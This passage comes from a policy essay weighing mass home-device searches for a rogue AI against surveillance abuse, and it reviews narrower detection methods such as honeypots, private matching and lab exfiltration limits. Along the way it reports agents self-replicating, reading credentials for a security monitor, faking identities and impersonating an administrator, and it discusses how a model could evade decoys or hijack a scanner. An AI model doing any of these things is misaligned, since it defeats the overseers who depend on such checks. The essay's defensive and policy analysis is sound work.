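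Twelve cases in a decade is few for an agency with tens of thousands of staff, but the figure includes only people who were caught or confessed. Employees with access to a database of home networks would face similar temptations. They could use it to see when a former partner is at home, or whether someone else's phone has started to appear there at night.

### Britain's secret phone records

Britain had its own phone records programme. The Telecommunications Act 1984 let ministers give phone companies secret instructions in the interests of national security. GCHQ from 2001 and MI5, the domestic security service, from 2005 used this power to obtain records of who had contacted whom, when and from where. An ordinary reader could not have told from the act's wording that it allowed this.

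The purpose was to find terrorists, spies and serious criminals, and the agencies used the data heavily. MI5, which kept the data for a year, made 20,042 applications to search it in 2015. Anderson's 2016 review accepted that the power had operational value.

The government did not admit that the programme existed until November 2015, when it wanted Parliament to pass a new law. In a case brought by the campaign group Privacy International, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled in 2016 that the collection had been unlawful until that admission, because the public could not have known about it and supervision was inadequate. The case also covered other large databases of personal information. Intelligence staff had been scolded in a 2011 internal newsletter for using these to find addresses for birthday cards and check up on relatives.

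The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 gave the programme a public legal basis, but this did not ensure that the agencies obeyed the law. In January 2023 the tribunal ruled that MI5 had unlawfully held people's data between 2014 and 2019 because it lacked proper controls on storage and deletion. MI5 had known of the problem for years before it told the official overseer.

### Whether monitoring changes lawful behaviour

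People may change what they read or write because they think somebody is watching, even if nobody misuses the data. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. The Snowden leaks gave researchers a chance to measure it, because millions of people learned about the surveillance at the same time.

*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) counted monthly visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as car bombs and the Taliban, from January 2012 to August 2014. Visits had been rising until June 2013. They then dropped by between about a fifth and nearly a third, depending on how Penney measured the change, and continued to fall. Articles on less sensitive subjects did not show the same drop.

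This is good evidence that something changed, but it can't show why any particular reader stayed away. People also turn to such articles after news events. The Boston Marathon bombing two months before the leaks probably raised the earlier figures, which would make the later fall look larger.

Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker compared Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries before and after the leaks. They had asked people to rate how likely each term was to get someone into trouble. In the United States, searches for terms that people thought might cause trouble with the government fell by a few percent. Google publishes relative popularity rather than the number of searches, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. But the comparison between terms makes a general fall in internet use an unlikely explanation.

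Sören Preibusch, however, concluded in 2015 that the leaks briefly raised interest in privacy but caused little lasting change in how people protected themselves online. The findings can all be true, since learning to use privacy software takes more effort than avoiding a risky search.

No study appears to have tested whether searching for AI models would discourage people from running them. A hobbyist with a local model would know that a detector might flag it, while Wikipedia readers had no particular reason to think the NSA would question them. The effect could therefore be stronger than it was on Wikipedia readers, though on fewer people.

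### Which causes would apply to a rogue AI detector

The agencies in these cases often misused data they already held for another purpose. A scanner that compares files with a list on the device and reports only matches would leave very little to misuse, because nobody could pick out a party's donors or a protester's friends from a list of file fingerprints. Looking for software has this advantage over collecting speech, but the advantage would not extend to flow records or an agent's logs.

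Even the matches could be used for other purposes. If a government later banned certain open-weight models, it would already have a list of homes that had run them. A company might want the same list to find people using its software without a licence.

Secret interpretations of the law would be a greater danger in a search for rogue AI than in most police work. Few statutes mention self-directed software, so officials would be tempted to stretch words such as "entity" or "damage", as they once stretched "relevant". They would also have a legitimate reason for secrecy, because publishing a detection method would help the model evade it. Still, a scanner on people's own devices is harder to hide than a government database such as the NSA's phone records, which the public could not inspect. Programmers soon reverse-engineered the software for Apple's photo scanner.

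Weak controls on searches would almost certainly matter, because the scanner is designed to search millions of homes at once with one justification for all of them. If somebody added the fingerprint of a popular model to the list by mistake, the scanner would flag every household that had downloaded it. The NSA's experience in 2009 suggests that a large detection system can break its rules for years because no one understands all its parts. Checking software is safer in one respect, since engineers can test a new list on computers known to be clean before they distribute it, whereas the FBI could not run a similar test to learn whether a search for a campaign donor was justified.

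COINTELPRO, the telegram programme and Britain's collection of phone records had no end date, and each ran for more than a decade before outsiders could challenge it. Setting an end date has worked better. Section 702, for example, lapsed in June because Congress did not renew it, though existing court orders allow the collection to continue for now.

Renewing a power can also widen it. When Congress renewed Section 702 in 2024, it tightened the rules on FBI searches but added drug trafficking to the permitted subjects of surveillance and extended the law to more kinds of companies. It also told the agencies to enable vetting of all foreigners applying to travel to the United States. The surveillance court made the NSA and the CIA rewrite their rules for the drug data because the first version did not adequately protect Americans.

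If a law allowing searches for rogue AI expired only "when the threat is over", it might never expire, because nobody can prove that the last copy is gone. A fixed expiry date would at least force a vote on renewal. The definition of the target would matter as much in that vote as it did for the New Left. The fingerprint of a stolen model is a precise target, but "dangerous AI" could come to mean any agent that its owner had not registered.

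## Whether the danger justifies mass monitoring, and narrower ways to search

Agencies have often misused mass monitoring, but someone who expects a rogue AI to kill millions of people might accept the risk of misuse as the lesser evil. The most developed version of this argument comes from philosophy and mostly concerns other technologies.

### Bostrom's case for watching everyone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies and grey ones do some harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put it back. He imagines a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He considers it lucky that real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

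His reasoning about surveillance has five premises:

1. If technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition".
2. In that condition, states can't reliably stop every small group from committing a terrible crime, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and a few people would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves.
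3. If the means of destruction are cheap and available everywhere, then censorship, deterrence and control of materials won't stop all of those people.
4. To stop them, the authorities would have to watch everyone closely enough to intervene in time.
5. A system that could do this would take years to build, but the warning might come only days or hours ahead.

So there is a reason to build the system beforehand. Bostrom says the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the first premise is true, and he regards its truth as an open question. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade.

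Bostrom illustrates mass monitoring with a tag that everyone wears around the neck. Its cameras and microphones send everything to computers that look for suspicious activity and alert an officer. If the tag cost about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 percent of its economic output. Bostrom doesn't recommend this or give an overall verdict, and he told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance".

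*On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million want to, which is over 8,000 people worldwide. The objection matters less for a rogue AI, because a model could spread without anyone wanting a catastrophe.

Other parts of Bostrom's argument fit a rogue AI poorly. Nobody has shown that a model small enough for home devices could cause devastation on the scale he describes. The camera in his wearable tags would show a family watching television, but not the model running in their TV box. He acknowledges that prevention depends on whether observers can distinguish dangerous acts from ones that society doesn't want to prohibit, which they often can't do for a model on a home computer. His argument also supports suppressing only what an overwhelming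 majority strongly opposes, whereas running an open-weight model is a legal hobby.

### Tracking chips, and the exemption for home computers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, would track computer chips and some AI researchers, but not the whole population. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for those above 10²². Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

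Home computers fall far below that limit. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor them, and call doing so "certainly not morally desirable". But they cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. To keep the same level of protection, the limit would have to fall equally fast, from 16 chips to one in about two and a half years. They would therefore restrict AI research too, partly to prevent home computers from becoming dangerous. Although they fear extinction, they would rather restrict and monitor a relatively small group of scientists than watch everyone's computer.

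That exemption might end if an AI escaped. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) hope to leave consumer computers alone unless advanced models have already spread or need very little computing power. Their list of possible measures includes limits on the sale of gaming graphics cards and compulsory monitoring of some home hardware. They rate the readiness of such measures as low, a grade they give to technologies without a working prototype. They warn that finding a rogue AI on consumer devices could be "very difficult or effectively impossible".

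Tracking specialised chips wouldn't help much with small models. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of tracking methods, doesn't cover consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors. Air and colleagues point out that two of the Qwen models that copied themselves in the Palisade experiments were small enough to run on a high-end consumer card.

Many of the new monitoring tools also look for the wrong activity. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the electric current flowing to a graphics processor. The detector learned the patterns of current for idling and inference, then flagged anything different as possible training. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds. That is a strong result for checking a data centre's promise not to train models, but a rogue AI in a home mostly runs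 inference, which this detector treats as normal. The test also produced one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a card running all day would cause about 1,000 false alarms a year, although a single alarm is a poor basis for an estimate.

### When the monitoring is itself the danger

A system that can watch every home could help a government become impossible to remove. Bostrom warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide, and he calls a system that is built but not yet fully used "turnkey totalitarianism". Barnett and colleagues also include permanent authoritarian rule among the catastrophes that AI might cause. If a small chance of catastrophe can justify great sacrifices to stop a rogue AI, it can also justify them to avoid building the tools of a permanent dictatorship.

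Scher and colleagues reply that the present race is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligent AI. They would limit abuse of their treaty through international control, narrowly defined powers and transparency. This is a reasonable defence for inspecting data centres, but a much weaker one for monitoring homes, which their treaty avoids.

A rogue AI might also take over the system meant to find it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents read credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool. A national scanner would be far more useful to such agents. It would have an update system that reaches every device, as well as records of which homes have vulnerable devices and which copies of the AI the authorities have found. A search that stores less data and can't change the devices it examines gives an intruder less to exploit.

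### What governments could do after a model had spread

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, compares three last resorts. It considers only an AI that threatens humanity or the survival of the American government, and only measures with global reach that the United States might take quickly and alone.

One way to attack a rogue AI would be to explode nuclear warheads high above the ground, causing electromagnetic pulses that can destroy electronics. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 warheads, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Buildings weaken the pulse, and nobody knows how many devices inside them would fail. The damage to power grids could hurt people more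 than it hurts the AI, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack.

Shutting down the internet would be less violent but also unlikely to work completely. The United States could try to make the largest network operators withdraw the routes that direct traffic, but most of those operators are probably based abroad. It could more easily disable the servers at the top of the domain name system, because nine of the 12 organisations that run them have their headquarters in the country. Most lookups would then fail after about a day, but an AI could still use numerical addresses. Physically disconnecting the network would involve more than 1,000 exchange points, hundreds of undersea cables and many private links. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would still have to remove it from each device. They couldn't use a remote clean-up like the FBI's PlugX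 operation, which needed infected computers to contact a server.

The third option is to release another program against the rogue AI. It could copy itself widely to use up computing power, or hunt for the rogue AI and delete it. Vermeer thinks this is relatively more likely to succeed but highly speculative, because a program independent enough to defeat the rogue AI might itself escape control. An autonomous program would also be breaking into householders' devices, perhaps without a judge seeing a list of targets.

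Vermeer concludes that none of these tools is likely to be reliable and that prevention is therefore essential. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior American security officials during a worldwide cyberattack. Many similarly thought that an effective response might be nearly impossible if rogue AI agents were responsible and had spread as widely as in the scenario. Participants also chose incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. Gruetzemacher (2026), who proposes a plan for containing a rogue AI, found very little earlier work on what to do once one is outside human control.

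### How much early detection is worth

If the late responses are this destructive, finding an outbreak early is worth a lot. With copies doubling every three days, an outbreak discovered at 1,000 copies gives investigators about 30 days more than one discovered at a million. A simple formula shows how much support this gives to any particular search:

expected benefit = p × q × L

Here p is the probability that a dangerous model is spreading, L is the harm it would do if nobody contained it, and q is how much the search raises the chance of containing it beyond what other measures would achieve. Supporters of mass monitoring are right that a very large L can justify considerable sacrifices, but q may well be small early in an outbreak, when nearly all alerts are false and many infected TV boxes can't be scanned. To take invented figures, if laboratory records, decoys and ordinary security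 work would contain 60 percent of outbreaks, and searching every home raised this to 62 percent, q would be only two percentage points.

The comparison with nuclear explosions also applies only to the most extreme cases. Nobody would shut down the internet to stop a model that rents out home connections, so avoiding a shutdown can't justify searching everyone's home for such a model. The argument gives governments good reason to fund early detection, but not to choose the method that monitors the most people.

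No civil liberties group, government or AI laboratory appears to have published a detailed position in 2026 on searching home devices for rogue AI. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* lists incident response and monitoring of the AI ecosystem among its research priorities, but these are much broader subjects. Civil liberties groups have objected to client-side scanning and data retention, which suggests they would also object to searching devices for rogue AI, though a search for software might worry them less than a search of private messages.

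### Asking laboratories for proof

The narrowest way to look for a stolen frontier model is to check whether it left the laboratory. A developer could measure all the data leaving the servers that hold the weights and account for as much of it as possible. The unexplained remainder sets a limit on theft over the network:

shortest time to copy the weights = size of the weights ÷ unexplained data per day

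If no more than 1 gigabyte of the data leaving a laboratory each day is unexplained, copying out a 500-gigabyte model within that traffic would take at least 500 days. Compression would shorten that, and the calculation doesn't cover an employee who carries out a drive. Still, records of outgoing data would provide more information about an escape than a scan of a million homes, and they would mainly affect the privacy of the laboratory's own staff.

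Outsiders would need a way to check the developer's figures. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. The method is meant for verifying AI agreements, but an auditor might use similar records to test a laboratory's claim that no weights had left. It can't reveal computers that the operator hasn't declared, and it doesn't help with open-weight models. Recording must also begin before an incident, since a laboratory can't measure past traffic it didn't log.

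### Data centres, model hubs and payments

An agent program that rents inference has to contact a company, open or steal an account and get somebody to pay. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) draws on interviews with 14 specialists to assess 12 traces that an AI outside human control might leave. It considers traffic to inference providers the most reliable place to look, because the most capable models run at a small number of cloud companies. Unusual bills and purchases of computing power could provide further evidence. But the paper notes that less is visible from outside when an agent and its model both run locally, and its methods haven't been tested on a real escape because nobody has confirmed one.

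Cloud companies already hold much of the data needed for a search. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), their billing records cover the type of chips each customer uses, how long they use them, and how much power and network capacity they use. Customers lose little additional privacy if a company checks its own accounts for stolen credentials. They lose much more if it passes their requests to the government, because people tell chatbots about their health, work and relationships.

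Barnett and colleagues suggest strict identity checks at cloud companies, financial services and websites that offer paid work. These checks would expose every honest customer who wants to stay anonymous, and an agent may be able to pass them. In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, Moody (2026) considers the word "rogue" misleadingly human, but describes agents using false identities. During a British government test, agents created fake identities to deceive others. On a German-language wiki, OpenAI's agents opened an account whose name looked the same as an administrator's but contained a Cyrillic letter.

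A model hub such as Hugging Face could look for a small rogue model that spreads by making each new host download its weights from the hub. The hub could count downloads by model, hour and country without keeping customers' names. Thousands of home connections downloading the same old version of a model in one night would stand out and deserve attention, much as Kimwolf's control server did in Cloudflare's ranking. But a popular new app could cause the same pattern, and the count would miss copies that got the weights from one another.

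Some evidence is already public. Bollinger and colleagues point to an observatory run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, which has documented hundreds of incidents from AI conversations users shared online. Searching public posts mainly exposes people who chose to publish, but it would only find a rogue AI that somebody had noticed and written about.

### Decoys and safer devices

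A honeypot is a decoy machine that imitates a computer with weak security. It has no ordinary users, so any attempt to log in is suspicious. The researcher who runs it sees what attackers send and the addresses they send it from, some of which belong to households with infected devices. The researcher learns nothing about homes whose devices never contact the decoy.

If decoys make up a share d of all the addresses a worm might try, and the worm tries n addresses at random, then

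chance of reaching at least one decoy = 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

If 10,000 of the roughly 3.7 billion public IPv4 addresses were decoys, a worm that tried a million addresses would have about a 93 percent chance of reaching at least one decoy. Kimwolf reached TV boxes from inside people's home networks, so decoys on the public internet could have missed that part of its spread. Volunteers could put imitation TV boxes behind their own routers to catch this kind of spread.

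Telling an AI from an ordinary attack program is harder. Reworr and Volkov, researchers at Palisade, ran decoy servers that measured how fast attackers responded and hid instructions in their replies that a language model might follow but a fixed script would ignore. In about three months up to early 2025, they recorded more than 8 million attack attempts and identified only eight possible AI agents. AI agents have become much more common since then, so that count is a poor guide to how many are attacking now, but the experiment showed that researchers can look for them without monitoring any household. A capable model might learn to recognise and avoid decoys.

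Safer devices would slow an outbreak without identifying anyone. British law has banned shared default passwords on most new consumer internet devices since April 2024 and makes manufacturers state how long they will provide security updates. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted the same year, goes further by requiring secure default settings and, for most products, at least five years of updates. Its main duties apply from December 2027. The United States has chosen a voluntary labelling scheme. Requiring manufacturers to ship TV boxes with the testing feature switched off would have closed one of Kimwolf's main routes into them.

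If such rules halved the number of devices a worm could infect, the number of copies might double every six days instead of every three. To stop the number from growing, investigators would then have to remove about 11 percent of copies a day instead of 21. The only cost to households would probably be a slightly higher price for a box. But old devices stay in use for years, and a government would have to enforce the rules against online sellers of unbranded boxes, including boxes that ship with malware.

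### Scans that tell only the owner

A home user could run a program that lists every AI model and agent on their computer without sending the results to anyone. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes an open detector of this kind, which looks for local models, agents and the tools they use. Its developers built it for companies that want to find unapproved AI software, but tested it on one developer's own workstation, a laptop running the home edition of Windows. The test agents were artificial programs that constantly gave off clear signals, so the test provides little evidence about whether the detector would find a rogue AI that tried to hide.

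The owner of a device can judge an alert much more easily than a distant investigator, because the owner usually knows whether they installed the software. A student can dismiss an alert about a coding assistant in seconds without explaining it to anyone. On a shared computer, however, a parent or partner could use the same scan to find out what someone else is running.

Voluntary scanning reaches only part of the population. If 30 percent of households ran a scan that found 90 percent of the copies on their devices, they would remove 27 percent of the total at first, but copies in the other homes would keep spreading. The households that never scan probably also have the oldest devices. Pooling results without central control is another unsolved problem. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes methods for combining data from volunteer organisations as early-stage, and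 notes that no platform sits between all the participants in an open network.

Private matching helps when the list of files is secret. The company and the device can compare fingerprints without showing them to each other by using the fact that

(hᵃ)ᵇ = (hᵇ)ᵃ

Both sides can calculate a number h from a file's fingerprint. The device chooses a secret number a, and the company chooses b. For each large file, the device sends hᵃ, and the company raises it to the power b and returns it. The company also sends hᵇ for each model on its list, and the device raises these to the power a. A file's result equals a model's result only if the two match. Both sides keep only the remainder after dividing by a very large prime number, which makes it impractical to work backwards to h. The device learns which of its files are on the list, and the company learns only how many files the device checked.

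Google tested a related method in 2019 with a browser extension that warned people when their passwords appeared in stolen data. Nearly 670,000 people used it, and about a quarter of the warnings led to a new password. This is good evidence that private matching works on a large scale and that many people ignore even accurate warnings.

Matching protects the owner's other files, but it can't stop someone from adding a leaked document to the list. This would be rather pointless, though, if only the owner were told about matches. Telling the owner could also let a rogue AI in control of the device learn that its file was on the list, as a downloaded list could. If only the company were told, the AI wouldn't learn this from the protocol, but the owner would have to trust the company with the information. Neither version can recognise weights that somebody has changed.

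### Conditions for a compulsory search

A government might still want to compel a search if voluntary methods failed during a serious outbreak. Specific limits would make abuse harder, and the numbers below are only a starting point:

| Limit | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Declared trigger | Evidence from a laboratory or infected devices shows that a particular model is spreading between homes and threatens serious harm |
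| Court approval | A judge approves the exact detector and list beforehand, or within 72 hours in an emergency, and must approve any change |
| Ban on other uses | Nobody may use the results for another investigation, a copyright claim or a later ban on the model |
| Deletion | The operator deletes data on clean homes within 24 hours and on wrongly flagged homes within 30 days |
| Public error counts | The operator publishes weekly totals of homes searched, alerts, confirmed copies, false alarms and open cases |
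| End date | The power ends after 60 days unless the legislature votes to renew it on new evidence |

The trigger needs the most care. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, found no clear threshold in AI companies' safety frameworks for declaring an emergency. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers warning levels from 0 to 5, based on seven signs such as deception and unauthorised use of resources. At level 4, incidents are widespread, at least three signs appear together, the AI strategically conceals its actions, and somebody suffers measurable harm.

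The OpenAI incident arguably showed several of these features, but it gave no reason to search homes. A better trigger would use Sourbut's distinction between an AI that has broken out of a restricted system and one that has fully escaped. It should also depend on what the software is doing rather than on who released it, which investigators may take weeks to find out.

A ban on other uses will come under pressure the first time a search finds evidence of a murder. The ban is easier to keep if the search never collects such evidence, which is a strong reason to prefer checking for a match on the device over copying its files. The law should also let people sue over violations and require courts to exclude evidence investigators obtained by breaking the ban.

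Error counts would show how many alerts were wrong but not how many copies the search had missed. Inspectors could estimate the missed copies by examining randomly chosen homes with the owners' consent. If they found no copy in 3,000 homes, they could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than one home in 1,000 had one. In a country of 100 million homes, almost 100,000 copies could still remain, which is another reason for a fixed end date. One copy that doubles every three days would become a million in sixty days, so by then the public should be able to see whether the search is working.

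Bostrom's point about timing remains a serious objection, since a government can't write a law and test a detector in a few days. It could prepare both without collecting anyone's data, by testing the detector on volunteers' machines and passing a law that stays inactive until a court confirms the trigger. Bostrom suggests requiring several independent bodies to give permission before a surveillance system can operate. A scanner could be built to accept a new list only if a court, an independent inspector and the software's maker had all signed it. Until the trigger, the scanner should be an optional download, because a dormant scanner on every device would be the turnkey system he warns about.
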